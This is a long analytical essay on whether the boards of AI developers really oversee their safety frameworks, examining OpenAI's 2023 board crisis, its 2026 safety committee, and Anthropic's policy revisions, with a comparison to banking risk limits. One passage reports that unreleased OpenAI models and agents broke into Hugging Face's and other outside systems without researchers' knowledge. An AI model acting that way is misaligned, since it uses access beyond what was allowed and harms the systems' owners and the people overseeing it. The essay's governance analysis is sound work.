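In the examples so far, the drafter has wanted laxer rules than the board, but both models also apply when the drafter wants stricter ones. Safety researchers may have chosen their work because they worry about AI more than most directors do. Suppose the present rule is 4, the board wants 7 and a safety team wants 9. If the team controls the proposal, it can offer 9 and the board will accept, since 9 is closer to 7 than 4 is. The company ends up with a stricter framework than its directors would have chosen. People who fear lax rules may welcome that, but the board has lost control of the result, as it did with a laxer drafter.

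The more doubtful assumption is that there is a single drafter. In a large company, a safety team might write the first version, lawyers revise it and the chief executive decide whether it goes to the board. If he wants 3 and the present rule is 4, he won't send the board the team's proposal for a 9. If the present rule is 9, he can have the team's draft rewritten as a 5. The team may then have no power, since power in Romer and Rosenthal's model comes from controlling what is put to a vote.

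The outcome changes if two people with different aims must agree on a proposal. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. Suppose that both must consent, that the chief executive wants 3 and the officer wants 8, and that the present rule is 9. The officer will refuse anything below 7, because it would be further from 8 than the present rule is. The lowest rule the chief executive can get is therefore 7, which happens to be what the board wants. This protection works only if the officer is free to refuse. And if the present rule were 4, the chief executive could block a change that both the officer and the board wanted.

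Letting several people each send the board a proposal would help it more. Romer and Rosenthal trace the proposer's power to his monopoly, because voters cannot hold out for something better if nobody else may offer it. With the present rule at 9, a chief executive who offered 5 would lose to a safety team that offered 8. To win, he would have to propose something above 6, and further rounds would push both proposals towards 7. Rival proposers would also have a reason to point out weaknesses in each other's evidence.

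OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework comes close to this, since it lets several people propose an amendment. But OpenAI does not promise to show the directors proposals that management has rejected, so the directors may still see only one proposal.

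## Nominal and real oversight

A board with a vote on every change can end up adopting whatever the drafter prefers, as Aghion and Tirole's model of authority shows. Directors without a vote may still get their way if managers expect them to reverse a bad decision. Written powers are therefore a poor guide to influence, and a better test is what would happen in a disagreement. When a draft or decision is one the directors would judge wrong if they understood it, their oversight is real if they would find out in time and could change the outcome, and nominal if not.

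How the decision turned out doesn't matter for this test. Suppose managers skip a safety review that the directors would have insisted on, and the directors never hear that it was skipped. If the model happens to be harmless, the directors were just lucky.

### Five conditions

Managers might plan to release a model on Friday although one of its safeguards has failed a test, and the directors might object if they understood this. For the directors to delay the release, somebody has to tell them early enough for them to meet before Friday, and they have to understand why the failure matters. They also need the power to delay it, which they have only if managers and engineers would obey them. Finally, they must be willing to use that power, which may mean opposing a chief executive they admire in a week when a competitor is launching something similar.

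Real oversight therefore requires information, time, competence, power and willingness. If each condition held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about one case in three. In practice the conditions are not independent. For example, directors who want to avoid a quarrel tend not to ask questions, so they also lack information.

A director is competent enough if she can tell when an explanation fails to answer her question and knows whom to ask next. She does not need to be able to design a test for hacking ability. Willingness is easy to overlook because a board without it can look diligent. The board in the earlier example that read all 60 pages and then deferred to management may have met every condition except willingness.

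A board's oversight can be real for some decisions and nominal for others. For example, it may have months to consider an amendment to the safety framework but only hours to consider a release.

### Why refusals are weak evidence

A lack of refusals doesn't show whether a board's oversight is real. If Anthropic followed its own procedure, its directors approved five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and there is no public sign that they turned one down. That record could come from a board that approves whatever it receives, or from one whose directors would refuse a weak draft, so the drafter asks for their views early and removes anything they would reject.

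Five approvals in a row are weak evidence of whether a board is attentive or passive. Suppose an attentive board refuses one draft in ten and a passive board refuses none. The attentive board would still approve five drafts in a row 59% of the time, so someone who initially thought the two kinds of board equally likely should then put the chance that this one is passive at 63%. If the drafter anticipates objections so well that the attentive board refuses only one draft in fifty, that chance is under 53%, barely above the initial 50%.

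A board's record of approving management's drafts doesn't show that the drafts were good, since a passive board would have approved bad ones too. A refusal by itself is also weak evidence of real oversight, because directors may reject something trivial, and a manager can add a clause for them to strike out.

Changes made between the first version directors saw and the one they approved are better evidence of real oversight, as are proposals that management withdrew after a director objected and conditions that the board attached to its approval. Companies seldom publish any of this, so the public has learned more about boards from the sworn testimony and board minutes in lawsuits than from safety frameworks.

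### OpenAI's board in 2022 and 2023

In November 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the non-profit board that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He was back within five days. Those facts are undisputed, but much of what is known about the relationship between Altman and the directors comes from the participants. Several of them testified in 2026 in the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accuses Altman and OpenAI of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission. The testimony was under oath, but it formed part of one side's case.

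Helen Toner, an OpenAI director when ChatGPT launched, testified that the board had learned of the launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*). Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that Toner had seen screenshots on Twitter. Toner was not surprised, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things." She took this to mean that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company.

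Two other former directors gave similar accounts. Tasha McCauley testified that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Shivon Zilis said the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release without any communication with it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Zilis is not neutral, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. But in all three accounts, management did not consult the board.

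Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board after the dismissal, gave a partial answer in The Economist in 2024. They argued that ChatGPT had begun as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. They have a fair point that the launch did not look very dangerous. No board wants a warning before every product release, and few people inside or outside OpenAI expected this one to matter so much. But their argument does not contradict the claim that the directors weren't told.

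If the former directors are right, the board's oversight of the launch was nominal because, as at Blue Bell and Boeing, the board wasn't getting the information it needed. Directors who thought the launch unwise would have learned of it when the public did. They could still have ordered OpenAI to withdraw the product, but that is much harder than delaying it.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo made a more serious allegation, that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was required. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Molo put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on non-profit governance. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that Molo would prove the allegation, so his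 answer is not evidence for it. The principle is still sound, so a good outcome does not count in a board's favour here.

OpenAI's lawyer objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied that he did not need technical knowledge to evaluate a board's responsibilities. That was true of whether the directors should have been told about a skipped review, but they would have needed more technical help to decide what a completed review showed. Toner called building AI models "more like alchemy than chemistry", as Lopatto noted, and said the methods of OpenAI's safety board (an internal review body, separate from the directors) had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Even directors who received every result would have had rather weak evidence.

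By November 2023 the directors' main complaint was that they could not rely on what they were told. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed. According to The Mendocino Voice, she said the board's concerns about Altman included resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior colleagues, and that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

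Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman told the court Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, while Musk's lawyers used former colleagues' testimony to attack Altman's credibility. Musk's motives matter for the lawsuit, but they don't settle whether the directors' complaint was justified.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors rather than to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond.

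These findings limit what the episode can show about safety frameworks, because the directors were not overruling a particular safety decision. But a board that distrusts its chief executive's reports on other subjects can't safely rely on his reports about safety. By McCauley's account, the board generally lacked the reliable information that oversight requires.

The dismissal also shows why formal power is not enough. The directors had an undisputed right to remove Altman and used it. Then nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Within a week of the dismissal, the board agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. When a company's main asset is its staff, the board may not be able to sustain a decision that the staff refuse to accept.

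Dismissing the chief executive is also a clumsy way to deal with a disagreement about safety. A director who wants engineers to repair a safeguard needs a smaller power, such as the right to hold a release for two weeks. Employees are much less likely to resist a delay than a dismissal. Without such a power, the board can only remove the chief executive or do nothing, and it will often do nothing.

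The new board may also have lost some competence as it gained stability. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she had worried that the replacements lacked the safety experience of the directors who left. Her testimony, which The Mendocino Voice also reported, is one employee's impression.

### OpenAI's committee in 2026

Three years later, OpenAI had a safety framework and the SSC to oversee it. The committee had far more to do in the summer of 2026 than the old board had when ChatGPT launched.

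In July, unreleased OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* describes a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents entered outside systems without the knowledge of the company's researchers. In such cases, directors can be uninformed even if nobody conceals anything. Managers can't report what they haven't noticed, so a rule requiring them to report every serious incident would not have helped until somebody detected the intrusion. According to Axios, OpenAI said in August that it was adding stronger monitoring throughout development. In a case like this, stronger monitoring does more to keep the board informed than another reporting requirement would.

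The company first paused some of its work on Astra, although that model had played no part in the Hugging Face breach (Engadget, *OpenAI slows down Astra development due to cybersecurity concerns*). Later in August it disclosed that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. Its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold. On 1 September it announced that it would limit access to Astra's advanced cyber features because the model was considerably better at such tasks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). At the end of the month, Reuters reported that the company had shelved Astra's successor (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

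Axios and Engadget attribute the August decisions to "OpenAI" and mention no decision by the SSC. The person Axios quotes about them is the chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, who is part of management. The committee may have ordered some of these steps, or management may have consulted it or told it afterwards. The table sets out what an outsider would need to know to tell which happened.

| Decision | What would show how much influence the SSC had |
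| --- | --- |
| Response to the Hugging Face breach | When the committee first heard of the breach, and from whom |
| Partial pause of work on Astra | Whether it saw the test results before management chose a partial pause over a full halt |
| Two-week pause in training | Whether it could have made the pause longer, and who decided when to end it |
| Limited release of Astra | Whether it read the evidence on safeguards before the announcement, and could have delayed the release |
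| Shelving of Astra's successor | Whether management wanted to release the model and the committee objected |

The pauses show that OpenAI's managers were willing to slow down, at least for a while, which is good for safety. They do not prove that oversight was real, because a board's influence is visible only when it wants something that management does not. It is unclear whose view would have prevailed if the committee had wanted another month's pause and management had wanted to resume. There is no public example of the full board using its power to reverse management's decision.

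Silence doesn't prove that the committee was passive either. An incident this serious would normally reach a company's directors within days, and committees rarely announce that they have persuaded a chief executive to change his mind. OpenAI may also have had security reasons for withholding details of the attack during an investigation, but those reasons hardly apply to the date the committee met or to whether it approved a decision or merely heard about it.

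Time may have been the hardest condition to meet. OpenAI reached its August finding on Astra only the night before publishing it. The SSC could have met by telephone that evening, but it would not have had time to study the evidence. The committee's best chance to influence decisions made that quickly was to agree with management beforehand on how to fill the framework's gap on models that might have reached the threshold.

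OpenAI strengthened the committee in September, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined it and the non-profit's board. He had been on OpenAI's technical staff from 2017 to 2021. Raj reported that the day after he joined, Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Few new directors criticize their company so openly, and his statement is good evidence of competence and willingness. It doesn't show how the committee acted over the summer, because he joined after OpenAI had announced how it would release Astra.

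Christiano also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The pauses and the limited release meet that standard reasonably well because outsiders could observe at least some of their effects, but the SSC's contribution to them does not meet it.

### Anthropic's vote to loosen its policy

Anthropic's directors had a clearer role in February 2026, when version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the company's best-known promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) turned much of what that promise would have required into recommendations for the whole industry.

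Anthropic has published the new text of its safety framework and its reasons for the change, but not the board's vote, the Long-Term Benefit Trust's advice, or any earlier draft. Semafor attributes a remark about no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast" to a board member. The wording is very close to that of Holden Karnofsky, the staff member who led the drafting, so the remark is weak evidence of what any director thought.

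Karnofsky gives a much fuller account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), where he writes that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. His main argument, apart from competition, is that the old policy set goals the company could not reach. Its higher levels implied protecting models against theft by state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that their models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the business so tightly that the effect would be similar.

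He also doubted that a pause by one company would alarm anyone else, because the company might be in what he calls the "grey zone", where it can't show whether the risk is low or high. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its protections against biological and chemical misuse because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in the grey zone would be asking the world to react to a danger it couldn't demonstrate.

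Karnofsky's most important argument for a board concerns the information it receives. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop or slow down unilaterally. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. But if he is right about the pressure, the strict rule risked biasing the evidence that reached the directors, who might never have learned that a model had triggered it.

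That is a real cost of strict rules, but it does not show that the board had to loosen this one. The board could have given the assessment to people who would not suffer from the result. It could also have kept the old promise until Anthropic needed the policy's escape clause, which allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. Karnofsky says this second option would not obviously have been wrong. He rejects it mainly because staff would have had to work from two incompatible plans, and because abandoning a promise at the last moment would send a worse signal than revising it early.

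Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, reached a similar conclusion from outside the company. They were rather negative about the change at first, but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than keeping a commitment Anthropic would not follow. They worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also suggest additions that would have placed little burden on Anthropic, such as a minimum investment in its safety goals, or a requirement for the board to sign off before the company deploys models above a certain level of ability. Directors could have asked for either in exchange for their approval, and may have done so without success.

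In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits the company with admitting the change in advance but argues that it broke promises people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that the old policy was obviously unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it. Habryka still thinks the company should be held accountable for breaking its word. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, he recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it, though he accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it was binding.

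Another objection in the same comments is that somebody who can change a commitment at any time has not made one. This is a strong argument against relying on a company's voluntary policy, but less clearly one against its board. Delaware law does not let directors sign away their power to reconsider, and a board that could never correct a mistaken framework would be a poor overseer. People who wanted Anthropic's commitments to be binding needed something outside the policy, such as a statute or a provision in the company's certificate of incorporation.

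Approving a looser rule therefore does not in itself show that the board's oversight was nominal. If the directors studied the alternatives, found Karnofsky's reasons convincing, and would have refused a draft they thought wrong, their oversight was real even if they decided wrongly. If they would have signed anything the chief executive and the RSO sent them, it was nominal even if the new policy is better. The published documents are consistent with either case.

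A few facts somewhat favor the kinder interpretation. The drafting took long enough to give directors time to consider it, and the main question, whether one company should promise to stop when its rivals will not, does not require expertise in testing models. But the chief executive who had to propose the change also sits on the board. Some commenters also complained about financial conflicts of interest, since people at Anthropic stand to gain from its growth. Karnofsky is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. None of this shows that anyone argued in bad faith, but it gave directors good reason to seek advice elsewhere.

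Whatever the quality of the board's vote in February, it was a use of real power, and one effect was that management would need the directors' consent less often. Under the old policy, if a model crossed a threshold before the required protections were ready, management had to use the escape clause or ask the directors to amend the policy. Under version 3.0, management can usually go ahead and tell the board afterwards.

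### The sceptic's argument

A sceptic might say that these histories differ only in their details, because in each of them the directors depended on the people they were supposed to supervise. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Oversight is real only if directors have information that does not come from management.
2. The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic get their information about safety from management.
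3. So their oversight of safety is nominal.

Directors can learn a good deal from a source with a stake in the outcome when it tells them something against its own interest, so the demand for independent information is too strong as it stands. OpenAI's managers had no obvious commercial reason to invent the finding that Astra might be Critical, since it led them to restrict their own work. Independence is also not sufficient. Toner's screenshots of ChatGPT came from outside management, but they reached her when the product was already public.

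The counterfactual test requires that a false or incomplete account from management would come to light before it was too late. The sceptic can fairly reply that this still leaves a large problem, because directors can't learn from management's admissions what managers left out. Boeing's directors received plenty of information but had no dependable way to notice the gaps. So a weaker form of the premise still holds. A board needs some way to catch management's omissions, and a source that management does not control is usually the best one.

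The claim about where the boards get their information is only partly true, at least of Anthropic. Its directors receive the internal criticism of each Risk Report, and under version 3.0 most employees can read the unredacted text, so many people could challenge a misleading passage. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. A report about the RSO must go to at least one director, but there is no similar guarantee for a report about the chief executive. About once a year an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good.

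Williams and Freund doubt that this provides much independence, because Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy requires a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that could dramatically accelerate research.

When Anthropic does commission such a review, it may come too late. The outside reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. If the directors get a report on 1 June, the reviewers might get it on 8 June and publish their view on 8 July. By then the chief executive and the RSO have made their decision. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board's review, which would make them far more useful to the directors.

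The claim is harder to answer for OpenAI. The SSC can demand reports, but management writes them. A member with Christiano's background can tell when a report is evasive, but he still needs somebody to tell him which report to ask for.

The conclusion goes too far even if both premises are roughly right, because it treats all safety oversight as the same. To judge an amendment, a director can compare the old text with the new, read what outsiders think of the idea, and ask why the drafter rejected the alternatives. She doesn't have to trust management's test results to decide whether a company should promise to pause even if its competitors don't. Anthropic's directors could have exercised real oversight of version 3.0 with little more than the old and new texts and a few weeks to argue about them. The sceptic's argument is much stronger when a board is overseeing the release of a particular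 model, because most of the evidence then consists of tests that management chose, ran and summarized.

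## Review rights over drafts, exceptions and later changes

To judge an amendment, directors need the old text, the new text, the arguments against the change and time to read them all. They can count on getting all of this only if the company's rules entitle them to it. These review rights range from commissioning a draft to refusing it. A board needs further rights once the framework is in force, because managers can change its effect through exceptions, interpretations and amendments that they consider too minor to report to the board.

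### Commissioning a draft and seeing it early

A board with the right to commission a draft can name the problem, choose who writes the proposal and set a deadline. Without that right, directors can only react to proposals, and a lax rule stays in place because nobody proposes a stricter one. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board has no procedure for initiating a change. Its directors could still order a draft under their general authority, but when this isn't routine, it can look like a vote of no confidence.

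Directors also need to see a draft while its author can still change it without missing a deadline. Anthropic's policy sets no minimum time between a proposal and the board's vote. The company's experience with outside reviewers shows why late review is a problem. METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In May, METR (2026) published two reviews, one of the report as it stood in late April and one of the revised version it expected Anthropic to produce. The second, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), argued that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before automating it fully. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the reviews covered.

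### Objections and rejected options

Drafters know who objected and which alternatives they dropped, but the finished text seldom shows either. Directors who can't see this history may mistake the drafter's preferred option for the only workable one.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive each Risk Report with colleagues' criticism of it, which gives directors part of the drafting history. The drafters may also use that criticism to improve the report, so a director may read an objection to a passage that is no longer there. She would need the earlier draft to see which objections the drafters accepted.

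The policy has no such rule for its own amendments, so if the chief executive and the RSO propose a weaker threshold, they don't have to attach their colleagues' objections or the options they rejected. The directors could therefore know less about dissent when they vote on the framework than when they read a report written under it.

In 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on misalignment risk, along with an internal review by its Alignment Stress-Testing Team and an external review by METR. METR had received the unredacted report and a draft of the internal review (METR, 2025). A board that votes on a safety framework could reasonably ask for the same access.

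### Outside advice

Directors who doubt a draft but cannot test its claims need somebody else to examine it. In April 2026, version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, in public or in private, and Anthropic has promised to carry it out. Anthropic now needs the trust's approval when choosing reviewers, whereas previously it only had to consult the trust. It must also brief the trustees regularly, which helps them know when to request a review.

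The reviewers must have experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and no financial interest in Anthropic. They see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Unless the trust requests a review, Anthropic has to commission a full one only for significantly redacted reports on "highly capable" models. The board, the trust, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can each declare a report significantly redacted. But Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, so the trust's right to request a review matters most when the trust doubts that decision.

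The trustees can request reviews of Risk Reports, but not of amendments to the policy. They can reject reviewers whom Anthropic suggests but cannot appoint their own, and Anthropic does not have to delay a release while the reviewers work. The policy does not give the board an equivalent right to request reviews, although Delaware law lets directors hire and rely on outside experts.

An outside reviewer can reach a different judgment from management's. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic invited METR to examine its August Risk Report and gave it access to internal data for 11 weeks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold for automated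 research, while Anthropic believed they had not.

The review came out 83 days after the Risk Report, too late to affect the decisions in it. Anthropic also had the right to redact METR's findings. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic removed, from a related report of about 100 pages, most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic has good reasons to keep details of its training methods from competitors, but those reasons don't apply to its directors, who should be able to read the full version.

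### Amending, returning and refusing

The right to amend protects directors from a drafter who offers them only his preferred wording. It also lets them separate changes that arrive together. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework contained five changes. One required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a public Risk Report. Another reduced the number of employees entitled to read the unredacted version from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200, because Anthropic wanted to protect very sensitive information as the company grew. A director might still have supported the first change and opposed the second, but without the right to amend, she would have had to accept or reject both.

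Sending a draft back is useful when directors want better evidence or want management to study another option. They can ask a question, set a date for the answer and leave the old rule in force until then. If they can only vote yes or no, unsure directors will often vote yes, because voting no looks like an accusation.

The board's other review rights depend on its right to refuse a draft. If management can adopt a draft over the board's objection, the directors' questions and amendments are only advice. But a board that strongly dislikes the old rule has little freedom to refuse a new one, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model.

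### Exceptions

An exception lets one case depart from a rule that otherwise stays in place, so whoever grants exceptions has a large say in how strict the rule is. The person who needs an exception should not be the one who grants it, and each exception should have a written reason and an expiry date. A 30-day exception renewed eleven times lasts nearly a year and effectively amends the rule.

Anthropic's policy has no separate procedure for exceptions. The company promises to report noteworthy departures from the protections in a Risk Report and to make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting departures do not significantly increase the risk. The second promise does not cover temporary departures, and the policy doesn't define "temporary".

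In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. Its new policy extended the interval to six months because rushing made the tests worse. The reason was sensible and the delay hardly matters, but directors should know when an amendment would permit something the company has already done in breach of the old rule.

A board's right to approve exceptions does not help with failures that nobody has noticed, because nobody will request an exception for them. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers. The disclosure worsened Anthropic's assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A monitor that reported any gap longer than a day to the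 board's committee might have helped.

### From version 3.1 to version 3.4

Anthropic's board had to approve every change in versions 3.1 through 3.4, however small. It still had to judge how much each change mattered, and Anthropic's own descriptions were not always a good guide to that.

| Version | What changed | How Anthropic described it | Practical effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.1, 2 April | Threshold for automated research | "Mostly clarificatory", with "some substantive changes" | A different baseline for measuring faster progress |
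| 3.2, 29 April | External review | New powers for the trust | The trust can request reviews and reject reviewers |
| 3.3, 26 May | Threshold for novel weapons | Better tracks the threat of concern | Covers smaller disasters but requires a more capable model |
| 3.3, 26 May | Updates between Risk Reports | A refined approach | Several small advances may no longer trigger an analysis |
| 3.4, 8 July | Threshold for automated research | A revision to settle further questions | A second baseline, which can only make the threshold harder to meet |

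Version 3.0 described the threshold for automated research as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April, Anthropic replaced this historical baseline with the rate it would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to research. In July, it added a second requirement that progress also be twice as fast as in the fastest extended period before AI contributed significantly, measured over at least three generations of models.

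An example with invented numbers shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose that AI capabilities improved by 8 points a year from 2018 to 2024 and by 10 in the fastest extended period, but would now improve by only 6 without AI's help. If February's text referred to progress in capabilities, it set the threshold at 16 points a year. April's text set it at 12, and July's at 20. A company whose AI capabilities were improving by 14 points a year would have been below the threshold in March, above it in May and below it again in August.

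Anthropic made the July change because it wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones ever faster, and not AI tools that merely offset a slowdown. By July the text also required that further acceleration "seems likely", whereas the April text required only that it "could" follow.

The change mattered more because it took effect a week before 15 July, the date of the models in the August Risk Report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's later estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That range includes the threshold of two, so the choice of baseline could decide the finding. The directors' vote on the July text may therefore also have determined the August report's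 conclusion.

In version 3.1, the novel weapons threshold covered models that could significantly help skilled teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. By version 3.4, damage comparable to COVID-19 was enough, but the model had to be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists throughout the design and use of a weapon. A model that could give a skilled team substantial help without being able to replace such a specialist might have met the old threshold but not the new one. Directors would need examples of such models to decide whether the new threshold was stricter.

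The change to the rule on updates between Risk Reports is easy to miss. Under version 3.1, Anthropic had to publish a risk analysis if it released a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report. Under the current rule, it compares a new model with every model whose risks it has analysed in public. Suppose the latest Risk Report covers a model that scores 100, and a 15-point rise counts as significant. Anthropic then releases a model that scores 108, with a public risk analysis, and later one that scores 116. The old rule would have required an analysis of the last model, which scores 16 points more than the one in the Risk Report. The current rule does not, because the last model scores only 8 points more than the second, which Anthropic has already analysed.

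### Who interprets an unclear term

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for automated research. It based this determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). If Anthropic was still using July's wording, it was applying the version of the threshold that was hardest to meet, which counts against any suspicion that it had rewritten the rule to avoid ever meeting it.

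A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety document for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The company judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. Zinner argues that both findings can be true because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi objects that, after METR's report, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that the model had met the threshold.

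It matters whether the company or one of its models has met this threshold, because Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model as one that it concludes has crossed it. Compulsory external review and the company's promises to delay development in certain circumstances both depend on that term. If the company has met the threshold but none of its models has, it is unclear whether those provisions apply to its existing models. The policy leaves such judgment calls to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO).

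A board could reserve the right to interpret the framework when the interpretation determines whether a safeguard, delay or review applies. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) could settle other questions of interpretation and record each ruling where directors can read it. Since early 2026, Anthropic's employees have been able to make informal inquiries about possible violations, and a list of their most common questions would show the board which terms are unclear.

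### Material changes and fresh approval

At OpenAI, whoever decides which updates to the Frontier Governance Framework are "material" also decides which ones the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sees. The drafter is badly placed to make that decision, because someone convinced that a change is right tends to see it as a clarification rather than a material change.

A more reliable method is to apply the old and new texts to the same cases, including the company's current models, its next one and a few invented ones. The change is material if, in any of these cases, it alters whether a model has crossed a threshold, which safeguards apply, who decides or who must be told. By this test, both revisions of Anthropic's threshold for automated research were material. Renaming its misalignment threshold, previously called "High-stakes sabotage opportunities", was not material because the definition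 stayed the same.

Directors should also receive a list of the changes that management considers immaterial, and any single director should be able to put any of them to a vote. Reading forty such changes a year, at five minutes each, would take a director a little over three hours.

The list should show the exact wording, because summaries tend to leave out what a company has removed. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each level of danger before it built models at the level below. It recorded this in the policy's changelog, but its website summary mentioned only a new commitment to reconsider the thresholds. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported two months later that readers could find the removal in a marked-up copy linked from the same page. Anthropic keeps a better record of its roadmap. Its *Frontier Safety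 Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of goals that the company has completed or meaningfully modified.

Small changes can also add up. Ten amendments that each weaken a safeguard by 3% weaken it by about 26% in total, even though none may seem worth debating. A board should therefore reapprove the whole framework at least once a year, and sooner after a serious incident or when a model crosses a threshold. The old text should stay in force until the vote, so that management cannot use an expiry date to pressure the board into approving a new one.

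The European Code's yearly assessment gives OpenAI a natural occasion for board review. OpenAI promises to show its Safety and Security Committee material updates, but an assessment that recommends no change produces no update. The committee may have to use its power to demand reports to see such an assessment.

### How banks approve risk limits

Banks have a more developed version of this arrangement. In 2013 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, published principles for the frameworks banks use to set their risk appetite, or how much risk they are willing to take. Under these principles, the chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer help develop the framework, and the board approves it and holds them to it.

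In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) adopted its heightened standards in 2014 for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In December 2025 it proposed raising the threshold to $700 billion, which would exempt all but the largest banks. Under the standards, risk managers independent of the business units design the risk framework, and the board or its risk committee approves it and any significant change. The board or committee also reviews the statement of risk appetite at least once a year. The bank must have a procedure for deciding when to tell the board and the OCC about a breach, based on its severity.

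AI companies could copy most of this by having a risk team outside product development draft the framework, requiring the board's approval for significant changes, and deciding beforehand which breaches go to directors immediately. "Significant" raises the same difficulty as "material", but a bank's supervisor can question how the bank applies the word. Few AI developers face anyone with comparable access and powers.

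The limit itself transfers less well to AI, because banks can count their losses. A trading desk with a $50 million limit has either exceeded it or not. If a bank's model predicts that losses will exceed some figure on 1% of trading days, that should happen two or three times in a year of 250 trading days. If it happens ten times, the model is probably wrong.

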